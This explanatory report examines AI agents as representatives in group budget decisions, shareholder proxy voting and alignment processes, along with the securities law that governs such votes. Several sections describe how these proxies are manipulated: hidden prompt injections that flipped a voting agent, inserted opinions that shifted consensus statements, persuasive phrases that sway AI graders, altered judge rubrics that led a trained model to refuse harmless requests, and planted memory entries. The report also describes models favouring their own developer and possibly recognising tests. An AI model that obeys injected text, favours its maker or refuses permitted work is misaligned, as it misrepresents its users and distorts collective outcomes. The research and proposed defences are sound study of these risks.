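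Other experiments also suggest that models give weight to long arguments and capable speakers. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent read five others' opinions before answering questions with known answers. When one of the five argued for a wrong answer, lengthening its argument from one sentence to three paragraphs made the reader less accurate on most tasks. Wrong arguments from more capable models also reduced accuracy more. The models were older than those in the budget experiment, but the Policy Writer similarly reads several opinions and decides what to make of them.

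The advantage of speaking late depends on the format. In *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026), three agents debated multiple-choice questions for four rounds, and the majority answer won. Speaking first gave an agent more influence, probably because it answered independently and the others read its answer before giving theirs. In the budget discussions, the Policy Writer writes each draft just after the last agent has spoken, which may be why late arguments have more influence. Less agreeable agents gained influence in both studies.

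### One agent each, but unequal influence

Anthis and colleagues gave every agent one message per round to keep the discussion balanced, because speaking time in human groups is often very unequal. The five users had equal formal representation, but their influence still varied with their agents' instructions, position and model. Giving users equal votes therefore doesn't guarantee them equal influence if their agents argue before a model writes the result.

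Some inequality may be fair, because people with strong, detailed views have good reason to want a longer or firmer argument, and a simple vote doesn't show how much they care. But the researchers assigned these instructions at random, so the agents gained influence whether or not their users felt strongly.

If every user gave their agent the same instructions, the advantage would disappear, but the discussion would be much longer. Over three rounds, five agents produce 1,500 words at 100 words per message, compared with 75 at five words per message. In practice, only some users would learn what works. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, partly because some people were better at instructing an agent, a skill the paper calls "machine fluency".

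People may not notice that their agent is weaker than others. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. When the larger Claude Opus 4.5 represented them instead of Claude Haiku 4.5, sellers got $2.68 more for the same item and buyers paid $2.45 less, while the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair.

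Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect in Project Deal. The budget experiment differed, possibly because a buyer can walk away from a pushy seller, while everyone in a budget discussion gets the same result. Project Deal's sample was also small enough that it could have missed a modest effect.

### What people thought of their agents

The human experiment was completed by 814 people recruited through Prolific, and the researchers excluded 68 who failed an attention check. Quotas matched the sample to the US population by age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person tried three processes in random order, each on a different topic, and rated them from 1 to 10 at the end.

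| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Joined a discussion with four agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Agent representative | Gave an interview, after which an agent joined the discussion for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to the Policy Writer, which then wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

People rated direct discussion and agent representatives about equally fair, and both fairer than the single AI. According to Anthis and colleagues, agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches people's answers to the questionnaire after each process. By the same calculation, agents closed about 58% of the gap in the final comparison and about 40% in the ratings people gave during the processes.

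Participants generally said their agents had represented them accurately. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since people in the British study of home energy use were also satisfied with agents that often disagreed with them on new questions. Perceived accuracy also explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between direct discussion and representation, which may instead reflect a wish to stay in control. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), users preferred an AI that only gave advice to one that negotiated for them, even though access to the negotiator increased the gains from trade and access to the adviser did not.

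The researchers also randomly varied how cooperative each person's agent was. Relative to taking part directly, people liked being represented more when their agent was less cooperative. One participant with a more cooperative agent complained that it "was steamrolled". Providers that want satisfied users therefore have a reason to make their agents less cooperative, which would also give those users more influence at other people's expense.

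Participants' preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after an agent represented them. Some of this movement may be inconsistency rather than an effect of the discussions, because people rarely divide a budget the same way twice. The small difference between the two processes may understate what people lose by delegating. These participants followed their agents' discussions and rated them after each round, but a user who never reads the discussion can't learn from it.

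Participants were most excited that agents could handle technical subjects, and most worried that people could manipulate the agents. About 80% were moderately or extremely worried about this. Their next biggest worry was bias, followed by a loss of diversity in the views under discussion.

Each participant was the only human in the process. The other four agents represented or played invented people, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when real people's agents compete. Participants also didn't choose how assertive their agents should be. They had not tried a discussion among humans, and their opinions split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare one with an agent representative.

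### How much people tell their agents

An agent's arguments also depend on what its user has told it, and users may have reasons to hold back. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, study this with a mathematical model of two people, Alice and Bob, planning a weekend activity. Each has an ideal point on a scale from quiet to sociable, and each decides how much to tell an agent. The agent's expected answer is a weighted average of its user's ideal and the AI's prior, meaning what it assumes about people in general:

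answer = w × user's ideal + (1 − w) × prior

The weight w rises from 0 to 1 as the user reveals more. The joint decision is the average of the two agents' answers. Each person's loss is the squared distance between that decision and their ideal, plus a penalty for revealing information. This penalty rises more and more steeply and becomes infinite at full disclosure.

In equilibrium, when neither person can do better by changing how much they reveal, nobody reveals everything. People whose ideal is close enough to the agent's prior guess reveal nothing, because that guess already suits them. People with opposed preferences reveal more than people who agree, because each wants to stop the other from pulling the decision away from their own ideal.

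This example uses the cost function from Chen and colleagues' simulations and sets the prior, the AI's default, to 0. If Alice's ideal is 3 and Bob's is −3, each reveals enough to make w about 0.89, and the decision is 0, the same as if they had stated their ideals directly. If both want 3, each relies partly on the other's disclosure, so w falls to 0.67 and the decision is 2, a third of the way from their shared ideal back to the default.

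One person can also gain at the other's expense. If Alice wants 3 and Bob wants 0.5, direct participation leads to a decision of 1.75. With agents, Bob reveals nothing and Alice doesn't reveal everything, so the decision is about 1.22, which is closer to Bob's ideal. But the combined loss from missing the two ideals is never smaller with agents than with direct participation, so agents can leave the pair better off overall only by saving them enough time and effort.

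People are more tempted to rely on others in larger groups. Chen and colleagues model only two people, but extending their example to ten people who all want 3 lowers w to about 0.25. With 18 or more people, nobody reveals anything, and the group gets a default that no member wants. Real users may be less calculating, and an assistant that already knows its user well may need little extra information.

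### Limits on talking, and plain ballots

Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a speaking budget, such as ten messages to use at any point. Another idea is to have small committees of agents revise one another's proposals. Neither has been tested. A cap on messages may not help much, since every agent in the experiment already had the same number. A word limit and a rotating speaking order would more directly address two of the advantages, but it would be harder to equalise how firmly agents argue.

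Running every agent on one model would remove differences in quality, but the agents would share that model's default. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two other proposals, a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Matching agents by ability could work in a market, where people choose whom to trade with. It suits public policy less well, because the same policy applies to everyone, whether their agent is strong or weak.

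A plain ballot avoids the problem because the agents don't argue. Each agent submits the budget its user wants, and a fixed formula combines the budgets. Wordiness, stubbornness and speaking order then make no difference, although a better model may still predict its user's wishes more accurately. Agents would have to submit their ballots before any discussion, because Xu and colleagues found a first-speaker advantage even though their agents settled each question by majority vote.

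Averaging users' preferred budgets rewards exaggeration. Suppose four users want a project to get 40% of the money and a fifth wants it to get 60%. The average is 44%, but if the fifth user asks for 100%, it rises to 52%. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) describes rules under which nobody can gain by misreporting, provided that people judge a budget by its total variation distance from the one they prefer.

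With two projects, one of these rules adds "phantom" votes, spaced evenly from 0% to 100%, and takes the median of all the votes. For five users, the phantoms are at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. In the example above, the median of all 11 votes is 40% whether the fifth user asks for 60% or 100%. The phantoms also protect minorities. If three users want to give the project everything and two want to give it nothing, it gets 60%, whereas an ordinary median would give it 100%. With more than two projects, the rule moves the phantoms until the medians add up to 100%.

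These rules have drawbacks. Freeman and colleagues prove that no rule in this family can both divide money in proportion to support, as in the 60% example, and always choose a budget that can't be improved for some voters without making others worse off. *Truthful Budget Aggregation* (2024) proves that, for some sets of ballots, every rule in a broader class that rewards honesty produces a budget far from the average of the ballots. With four priorities, the gap on one of them can be 37.5 percentage points.

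A plain ballot also loses anything useful that a discussion might have produced, because agents can't correct a mistaken belief or propose something new. In the discussions of AI swarms, 35 of the 1,000 policies protected agents that report problems, much as whistleblower laws protect people. A ballot contains only the options its author included, and it doesn't protect proxies from instructions hidden in their text.

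An organiser that wants a discussion could still ask users for their preferred budgets beforehand and compare these with the result. If the result was consistently closer to the preferences of people whose agents ran on a particular model or wrote longer messages, the organiser would know that the discussion favoured them.

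## An AI delegate that changed its vote when the proposal was reworded

A plain ballot stops agents from arguing with one another, but each proxy still has to read the proposal, which its author may have worded to influence proxies. Andrew Hall, the Stanford political scientist who studied delegation in DAOs, tried this on two voting agents he had built and describes the results in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, from his research lab, Free Systems.

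### Two agents, two reversals

Hall's personal agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. He gave it a summary of his views on corporate governance, including a preference for transparency and a distrust of concentrated power. He then showed it a politically charged shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The agent recommended voting against it, for the same reasons Hall would have.

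Hall then added a message in characters that a model can read but a person can't see. It contained false claims about who supported the proposal and instructions on how to vote. The agent switched to recommending a vote in favour. Security researchers call this prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into text that a model is supposed to treat only as information. In Hall's experience, recent models often notice hidden text and warn the user, but not always.

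The other agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and imitated ISS. Hall wrote instructions based on ISS's principles, tried the agent on 35 real shareholder proposals, and got it to agree with ISS on over 90% of them. Small edits to the instructions noticeably changed the rate of agreement.

Without the ISS instructions, the model changed its vote in response to a variety of rewordings, but the agent instructed to imitate ISS resisted most of them. The exception was a proposal that Disney publish figures on its diversity efforts. The agent opposed it, as ISS did, but changed its vote when Hall added a visible section that suggested how to evaluate the proposal and claimed that major investors supported its ideas. Hall acknowledges that such a section would look out of place in a real shareholder proposal.

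### How much the reversals prove

Hall, who has no background in hacking, misled a capable model within about ten minutes. His test doesn't show how often such attempts succeed, because he doesn't report how many wordings failed or whether he ran each version more than once.

Repeated runs matter because a model may give different answers to the same prompt. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini compared the same pairs of answers many times. Its verdict never changed on some of the 12 questions, but on one it flipped 46% of the time. Suppose an agent votes against a proposal in 80% of runs, whatever the wording. One run before a rewording and one after would show a switch from "against" to "for" 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). Ten votes against under the old wording and ten in favour under the new one would practically rule out chance.

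Matching Hall on one proposal is also weak evidence that the agent knew his views. In a later class, 30 students voted on ten shareholder proposals and then trained agents to represent them. According to Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*, the agents, which ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, matched their students' votes 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. When the agents later traded votes in a simulated legislature, one voted against all of its student's preferences, and another switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. Nobody had tampered with the proposals, and neither agent gave a clear reason for its votes.

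Hall discloses consulting income from a16z crypto, which invests in blockchain companies, and from Meta, which develops AI models. Both companies might profit from voting agents, but these ties give him no obvious reason to exaggerate how easily the agents fail.

### One false opinion among five

Gudiño-Rosero tested prompt injection on a much larger scale, using data from a 2023 experiment in which British people wrote opinions on public policy in groups of about five. He replaced one opinion in a group with text meant to push the result for or against the policy, then had seven small language models write consensus statements. He kept only cases where the model's original statement matched the majority's position, which left about 35,500 pairs of statements to compare.

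Groups without a clear majority were the easiest to shift. When the inserted text supported the policy, 79.2% of originally ambiguous statements moved to agreement, compared with 58% of those originally opposed. When the text criticised the policy, 49.2% of ambiguous statements moved to disagreement, compared with 35.3% of those originally in favour. Direct orders and claims that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, invented experts or false statistics. The models seem to have mistakenly treated a participant's text as instructions more often than they responded to its arguments.

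In nearly every model, the same kind of attack changed more statements when the text favoured the positions of right-wing unionist parties than when it favoured those of left-wing parties that want independence from the UK.

Gudiño-Rosero then added three defences to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B. A detector deleted suspected attacks, other models reduced each opinion to a position and a list of reasons, and the model was trained further to reason through the count of positions before writing.

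| Defences in use | Statements with the wrong position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Detector | 47.7% |
| Detector and summarised opinions | 41.6% |
| Detector, summarised opinions and training | 20.2% |

The detector caught over 99% of the inserted texts and deleted no genuine opinions, yet nearly half the statements were still wrong. Most of those errors can't have come from the attacks. The untrained model was bad at counting opinions, so much of the later improvement probably reflects better counting. The full set of defences also changed the position of about 15% of statements when there was no attack. Gudiño-Rosero warns that attackers can study a published detector and write text that gets past it.

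An organiser that counts votes doesn't need a model to work out the majority, so a participant can't corrupt the result by manipulating such a model. A proposal's author can still corrupt the result, because every proxy reads the author's text.

### Why authors would write for the models

Proxies that run on the same model are likely to react alike to a given wording, while people's reactions vary. Suppose 45% of users support a principle and 55% oppose it, and half of each group have proxies on the same model. If the proposal's author finds a wording that makes a fifth of that model's opposed proxies vote in favour, support rises to 50.5% and the principle passes, even though every other proxy votes as its user would. The proxies that switch will probably be those with the least information about their users' views, since detailed instructions seem to have helped Hall's ISS imitation resist.

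Anyone with access to the model can also test hundreds of versions of a proposal in private and submit only the best one. If each version had an independent 1% chance of working, an author who tried 200 would have an 87% chance of finding at least one that worked. Hall expects campaigns to test drafts on the major models, much as website owners adjust their pages to rank higher in search engines.

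Some authors already hide text in their papers to sway AI reviewers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 research papers that ask for favourable treatment this way. These attempts may have achieved little. When *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested some of the hidden requests on a model, the model still listed weaknesses, and it had rated the papers highly even without the requests.

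Text can also influence several companies' models at once. Hall and Sho Miyazaki found that before Japan's 2026 election, major models consistently recommended the Japanese Communist Party to people with left-leaning policy views, although the party held less than 1% of lower-house seats. According to Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger*, they attribute this largely to paywalls and blocks on AI access, which limited the sources the models could read. The models came to share this slant without anyone attacking them, but an organisation that wanted to influence them could keep its own material freely available while others blocked access.

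### Three routes to capture

Someone can capture AI proxies by changing the text they read or the instructions that define them, or by controlling the model they run on. Simpler tools have similar weaknesses. Smartvote, a Swiss website, recommends candidates by comparing their answers to a questionnaire with the voter's. Candidates can misreport their positions, and the designers choose the questions and the scoring. Small choices at these stages can substantially change the recommendations, according to research described in *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026).

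Experiments have shown that both text and instructions can change how AI models judge. Some models also favour the company that made them, but it is only an inference that this would change the result of a preference vote. There is no known case of anyone capturing an alignment process in any of these ways, which is unsurprising because no developer appears to accept proxies' votes.

In an alignment process, proxies would read candidate principles and compare answers, which usually come from a language model. Participants may write the principles themselves, as they did in Huang and colleagues' project, so any participant could try to influence the proxies.

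Persuasive phrases can affect how an AI judges an answer even when they have nothing to do with the answer's quality. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added such phrases to incorrect mathematical solutions and found that all 14 models they tested as graders were susceptible. The most effective phrases appealed to consistency with the judge's past decisions. They raised the average score GPT-3.5 gave on one set of problems from 3.88 to 4.19 out of 5, one of the largest effects. Larger models were not much more resistant. Changes this small would matter mainly in close comparisons, but the phrases also worked when judges chose between two solutions.

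Training could spread such phrases without anyone intending it. If proxies vote more often for answers that flatter the reader, a model trained on those votes will learn to flatter. This is an inference from how reward models work, and human voters can have the same effect.

A change to a proxy's instructions can affect every vote it casts afterwards, while text in a proposal affects only the vote on that proposal. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that a harmful change can pass ordinary checks. They had a model repeatedly rewrite the rubric, the written criteria an AI judge uses to compare answers. They kept only versions that did at least as well as the original on a benchmark, then picked the one that made the judge disagree most with human preferences on a different set of questions.

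In the most extreme case, the judge's agreement with people on harmlessness fell from 82.6% to 54.7%, while its benchmark score rose by two points. A majority vote of three judges recovered only about 2 of the 28 lost points. Human reviewers who compared the rubrics generally preferred the altered versions, so reading them would not have exposed the problem. The altered rubrics also skewed the judgments of other companies' models.

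Ding and colleagues then trained models on the judges' choices. In one example, the altered rubric treated refusing to engage as the safest response, and the trained model refused harmless requests. An independent AI judge preferred models trained with the altered rubrics in about 40% of comparisons with models trained with the original rubrics.

A proxy also takes instructions from its user's stored preferences, and outsiders have started trying to change them. Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies over 60 days to plant favourable entries in AI assistants' memories. Most used a button for summarising a web page that also sent the assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Success varied between assistants and over time. The companies wanted to promote themselves, not to change votes, but a proxy could mistake a planted political opinion for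 something its user had said.

A proxy's provider has a conflict of interest if it is also the developer whose model the votes will shape, or a competitor of that developer. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They measured partiality on a scale where 0 means equal treatment and 1 means entirely favourable answers about the model's own company and entirely unfavourable ones about the others. The score was 0.15 for xAI's models, 0.08 for DeepSeek's, 0.05 for Anthropic's and 0.04 for OpenAI's. Google's, Meta's and Alibaba's models showed no significant partiality.

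Companies may have trained their models to protect the company, or the bias may be a side effect of training, for example on employees' writing. The models could also have developed it themselves. At each of the four companies whose models showed the bias, the newest model showed the least, which might mean that the problem is shrinking or that newer models are better at recognising tests.

An experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a preference vote. Coding agents picked the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all four, but the file randomly attributed them to different models, so an unbiased agent would have picked each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code picked answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and those labelled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label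 over the Claude Opus 3 label on general questions, but not on proofs.

Hiding the labels should therefore help, and Finke and Casper found no partiality when models graded answers without knowing who wrote them. But an organiser can't hide what a principle would do, and a proxy voting on whether AI companies should pay for the harm their models cause could easily work out which result would suit its provider.

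### Warnings and other defences

Hall suggests that providers warn users when small changes in wording would reverse a vote. A provider could have the proxy vote on several versions of a proposal with the same meaning and, if its votes differed, ask the user to decide.

Users could get too many warnings, because models may be sensitive to so many things. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), swapping the order of two answers changed between 17% and 50% of the verdicts of small AI judges, depending on the model and the test. At those rates, a proxy that cast 300 votes a year would send its user about 50 to 150 warnings about order alone. It would be better for the proxy to read the answers in both orders and abstain if its choices conflicted.

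Warnings could also miss false claims. If a proposal contains a false claim about who supports it, a faithful rewording will repeat that claim, and the proxy may vote the same way each time. Hall therefore recommends instructing agents to judge what a proposal would do and disregard claims about its supporters. This instruction might have prevented both of the vote reversals he described, but Hwang and colleagues found that instructing judges to resist persuasion only partly worked.

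Removing irrelevant information is more reliable than asking a model to ignore it. When Betley and colleagues asked the agents to load only the information appropriate for a fair assessment, the bias disappeared in Claude Code but not in Codex. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it in both. An organiser could delete invisible characters and claims about supporters from a proposal before any proxy sees it. The organiser should publish the original alongside the edited text, because the editor could also slant the vote.

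Hall also wants users to have a choice of models with different political leanings, and to treat an AI as one adviser among several. A choice of models would make it harder for one wording to sway every user's delegate, though Ding and colleagues' altered rubrics worked on models from different companies. Leaving the final decision to the user helps only if the user thinks about it, and the data specialists who worked with a secretly biased agent usually went along with the agent.

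An organiser could also test the wording by showing a random half of the proxies the author's text and the other half a plain summary. If 52% of the first half supported the principle but only 41% of the second, the wording would be affecting the result. The organiser could then ask a sample of users to read both versions and vote directly.

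## Who answers for an automated shareholder vote

If a misleading proposal leads an AI proxy to vote against its user's preferences, it has to be clear who is responsible. Shareholder voting raised this problem long before AI, because management companies vote on behalf of the people who invest in their funds, often following a proxy adviser's recommendation. American law places most of the responsibility on the management company.

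### The manager's duty to its clients

The law calls firms that manage other people's investments "investment advisers", but we call them "managers" here to distinguish them from proxy advisers. A manager that votes for clients owes them a duty of care and a duty of loyalty, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, restated in early December 2026 in its *Supplement to Commission Guidance Regarding Proxy Voting Responsibilities of Investment Advisers*. Under the duty of care, the manager must understand the client's objectives and vote in the client's best interest. It should also investigate enough to avoid voting on materially wrong or incomplete information. Under the duty of loyalty, it must disclose its conflicts of interest and get the client's informed consent to them.

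A manager that hires a proxy adviser keeps these duties and should review how that firm handles its own conflicts of interest. In a footnote, the SEC cites a case in which the Supreme Court held a bankruptcy trustee liable for breaches he knew his agents had committed. SEC Chair Paul Atkins said in a December 3 speech that managers remain responsible for their votes even when they use proxy advisers, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Chair Atkins Says Advisers Retain Responsibility for Proxy Votes* (2026).

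Earlier SEC guidance (2020) deals with software that fills in and submits ballots for investment managers. A company may publish a reply to a proxy adviser's recommendation after the software has filled in the ballot. If the manager learns of the reply well before the deadline, and the reply could reasonably change the manager's vote, the manager would probably have to consider it. The SEC also suggested that managers tell clients how much they rely on automated voting, since clients may otherwise be unable to give informed consent.

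The same guidance warns that a proxy adviser can see how its clients intend to vote before the meeting, and advises managers to check what their contracts let the adviser do with this information. An AI provider would have the same advantage on a much larger scale. If users' proxies had filled in their ballots on a principle that would restrict the provider's own products, the provider would know whether it was losing while it still had time to campaign or update the model.

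The law firm Seward & Kissel's *Revisiting RIA Proxy Voting Responsibilities* notes that managers must also keep voting records that let the SEC check their compliance. Mutual funds must publish their votes but don't have to explain them, so an investor can find out that a fund opposed a lobbying proposal without learning whether anyone at the fund read it.

An investor who is unhappy with a vote has few remedies. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979 that clients can't sue for damages under the Investment Advisers Act, the law that imposes these duties, so enforcement falls mainly to the SEC. It would also be hard to calculate what a single bad vote cost an investor.

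### Advice and the authority to vote

In 2020, the SEC tried to regulate proxy advisers more directly by classifying paid voting advice as "solicitation", which means asking shareholders for their votes or for the authority to cast them. Advisers would have had to file their recommendations with the SEC unless they disclosed conflicts of interest, gave companies access to the advice no later than clients received it, and told clients about any response from the company (Henderson, 2025, *Institutional Shareholder Services, Inc. v. SEC*). The SEC dropped the last two conditions in 2022 but kept the classification.

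ISS sued, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the definition was unlawful (D.C. Circuit, 2025). The court reasoned that an adviser who gives advice at a client's request isn't asking for the client's vote. Nobody disputed that proxy advisers were influential, but the law Congress wrote regulates solicitation, and influence alone doesn't qualify. The court also pointed out that a proxy is legally an authorization to vote on someone's behalf. Advice may affect how a shareholder votes without transferring that authority to the adviser.

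By this reasoning, an AI assistant that suggests a vote is like ISS, while an AI proxy that casts one is an agent and should carry more responsibility. Software that submits a pre-filled ballot unless somebody objects is harder to classify, because the user keeps the authority to vote but may never use it.

Proxy advisers still have duties of their own. The D.C. Circuit noted that the Investment Advisers Act makes most of them fiduciaries, who must act in their clients' interests. The Department of Labor has taken a similar view of advice to pension plans. Paid, ongoing advice tailored to a plan's needs will ordinarily meet its fiduciary test, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *DOL Guidance Creates New ERISA Risks for Proxy Advisory Arrangements* (2026). If the same principle applied to AI, a proxy that had learned its user's views over several months would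 have a greater duty to that user than a chatbot has to a stranger.

President Trump added political pressure in December with *Executive Order 14366* (2025), which describes ISS and Glass Lewis as foreign-owned firms that play a significant role in shaping the policies of America's largest companies. It directs the SEC's chair to consider making proxy advisers register and disclose more about their methods and conflicts of interest. The chair must also examine whether managers breach their duties by following advice on environmental, social and diversity issues for non-financial reasons.

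The order also addresses herding. Investors who act together as a "group" must disclose their combined holdings once these exceed 5% of a company's shares. The order raises the question of when managers that use the same proxy adviser become such a group, even if they have never spoken to one another. Brian Daly, the head of the SEC's investment management division, said in a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, that habitually following an adviser might be enough to raise this concern. The organiser of an alignment process could adopt a milder version of the idea by publishing the combined vote of all proxies that run on the same model, which would reveal a bloc without reducing anybody's vote.

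### Permission not to vote

Daly blamed the proxy advisers' power partly on the SEC, which he said may have made following an adviser seem like the safest choice. Many managers use the adviser's recommendations as their default. They could override it, but Daly said "we all know how much effort it takes" to do so (*SEC Investment Management Head Addresses Proxy Voting*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

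The December 2026 guidance clarifies that managers can agree with their clients to vote less, or not at all. It is aimed particularly at index funds and other passive strategies, which buy shares according to a formula. A manager might vote only on mergers and contested board elections, for example, or vote "abstain" on everything. Abstaining helps a company reach its quorum, the minimum number of shares that must be represented at a meeting. The SEC cites an estimate that about 3% of meetings would lack a quorum if index funds did not take part.

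*SEC says proxy voting is optional for advisers with passive clients* (Almazora, 2026) describes two further options. With pass-through voting, a fund's investors state their preferences or choose from a menu of policies, and the fund divides its votes in proportion. With mirror voting, the fund copies the split among the company's other shareholders. If they vote 60% in favour, the fund casts 60% of its votes in favour, and the result stays at 60%. Every arrangement requires full disclosure and the client's informed consent.

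Mirror voting would be more harmful in an alignment process than in a shareholder vote. Proxies that knew nothing about their users could copy the split among people who had voted for themselves. The percentages would stay the same, but the evidence would look stronger than it was. Organisers should therefore record such votes as abstentions.

### JPMorgan's in-house system

An asset manager can also replace its proxy adviser with AI. JPMorgan's asset management business decided to replace outside advisers with an internal system, Proxy IQ, for its votes at American companies, according to a memo that the *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2026. The system analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to the portfolio managers who choose the investments, so people still have the final say, at least formally.

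JPMorgan's asset and wealth management division manages less than $5 trillion, and Proxy IQ covers considerably less than that because part of the money is in bonds, cash and foreign shares. The figure of more than $7 trillion in press coverage is the total that clients hold with the division, including assets the bank only holds or trades for them.

JPMorgan's Proxy IQ makes it easier to say who is responsible for a vote, because the bank can't blame an outside firm for bad advice. It also removes a check, since ISS and Glass Lewis have their own duties to meet and reputations to protect. If the model misread a pay proposal, only JPMorgan's staff could notice before the vote.

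JPMorgan's mutual funds still have to publish their votes, and the firm publishes its voting guidelines. Researchers could compare the two, much as Lee and Souther compared ISS's recommendations with its rules. But JPMorgan doesn't have to publish what the system recommended or how often portfolio managers overruled it. The overrule rate would be especially useful, since a rate of 10% on contested items would show that managers were reviewing the recommendations. A rate near zero would mean either that the system was excellent or that the review was a formality, and outsiders would need the managers' reasons to tell which.

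Daly also promoted AI in his speech, imagining an agent that would read hundreds of companies' documents, assess them against a manager's stated values and recommend votes almost for free. He added that people would have to review its output and managers would have to consider whether others could audit it.

### Advice without a standard recommendation

Glass Lewis plans to stop issuing its standard recommendations in 2027. Clients will instead vote by their own custom policies or choose among several perspectives, such as one close to management's and one focused on sustainability. Most funds in Hu and colleagues' data already had custom advice, so the change matters most for the rest. It makes their responsibility clearer, because a fund that picked a perspective can't claim it merely followed expert advice. But if most of those funds pick the same perspective, they will still vote as a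 bloc.

There is little evidence so far that votes have become more varied. Randall (2026) reports in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* that average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9% in the 2026 season, the highest in recent years, but an average doesn't measure how much investors disagreed with one another. The number of proposals also fell from 951 to 789, and in November 2025 the SEC stopped reviewing most companies' decisions to leave proposals off the ballot, so the remaining proposals may simply have been more popular.

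Funds that let their investors choose a voting policy better show how much investors' choices vary. More than 900 funds did so in the year to June 2026, up from about 400 a year earlier. In Vanguard's program, two policies accounted for two-thirds of the participating assets, with 38% assigned to voting with the company's board and 28% to the fund's own policy. Only 1% went to mirror voting.

A more direct test would follow managers that stopped using a shared proxy adviser. If they then disagreed with one another more often on contested proposals, while managers that kept it did not, the adviser had probably been making their votes more alike.

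### Standing orders to vote with the board

Companies have also begun to offer automatic voting to individual shareholders. Individuals vote about 30% of their shares, compared with roughly 77% for institutions, according to *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026). Shareholders who join these programs give a standing instruction to vote as the board recommends at every meeting. In Goldman Sachs's program, they can still change their vote on any proposal or leave.

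The SEC's staff first accepted such a program in September 2025, from Exxon Mobil. A year later they accepted Goldman's and Tesla's, and said any company could copy Tesla's. Tesla's shareholders can enroll at any time, and the company envisions websites where people could sign up for several companies' programs at once.

The companies argue mainly that standing instructions to vote with management raise turnout. Giving one takes almost no effort, and it may match what many absent shareholders would have chosen, because individuals who do vote usually side with management. Shareholders are enrolled only if they ask to be.

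James McRitchie, an investor who campaigns on corporate governance, called the program "blatantly one-sided" and argued that shareholders should be able to set standing instructions based on their own priorities, such as climate protection or limits on executive pay. In October 2026, the SEC's staff said that companies don't have to offer an instruction to vote against the board. A company may, with some conditions, let people follow a third party's recommendations.

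Goldman has an interest in the result. In 2025, about a third of the votes cast opposed $80 million in retention bonuses for its two top executives, and holders of about a quarter of the shares did not vote. Out of every 100 shares, then, roughly 50 were voted for the bonuses, 25 were voted against them and 25 were not voted. If the holders of 10 of the unvoted shares had enrolled, opposition would have fallen from 33% to 29% of votes cast without anybody changing their mind. If the holders of all 25 had enrolled, it would have fallen to 25%.

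The effect could decide a closer vote. Suppose the board opposes a shareholder proposal, and 75 of every 100 shares are voted, 39 for and 36 against. The proposal passes with 52%. If the holders of 4 of the 25 unvoted shares had standing instructions to vote with the board, it would fail by 40 to 39.

These programs were little used in the 2026 season, so their effect is still unknown. But they show that valid consent alone doesn't make a vote informed. A shareholder may sign up because they trust the board on routine matters, and the same instruction will then also count as a vote for the executives' bonuses years later.

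A separate SEC proposal, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026), would let companies use their own judgement more often when they vote as a shareholder's proxy on proposals that are raised at the meeting but were not in the company's voting materials. Shareholders could opt out for their own shares, but those who overlooked the option would leave the vote to the company.

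### An AI representative for each investor

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay et al., 2025) proposes giving each person who invests through a fund a model trained on their preferences, which would predict how they would vote on each proposal. For investors who don't vote themselves, this could be more personal than following the board's recommendation. The paper suggests that the model might eventually also predict how the person would vote with much more time and knowledge.

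Low participation is the main reason for the proposal. Only about 2% of eligible investors took part in Vanguard's pilot, even though they only had to choose a policy from a short menu. Almazora reports that the program has since grown, from 82,000 investors with $9 billion to 507,000 with $151.3 billion in the year to July 2026. Some of this growth may come from wider eligibility. In a survey for Vanguard, 55% of investors expressed strong interest in such programs, but expressing interest takes less effort than enrolling.

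If the fund weighted each predicted vote by the person's investment, and the representatives of investors with 70% of its money favoured a proposal, the fund would cast 70% of its shares for it. One wrong prediction about a person with $500,000 would then move as many votes as wrong predictions about 50 people with $10,000 each. In an alignment process that gave each person one vote, the 50 mistakes would move 50 times as many votes as the one.

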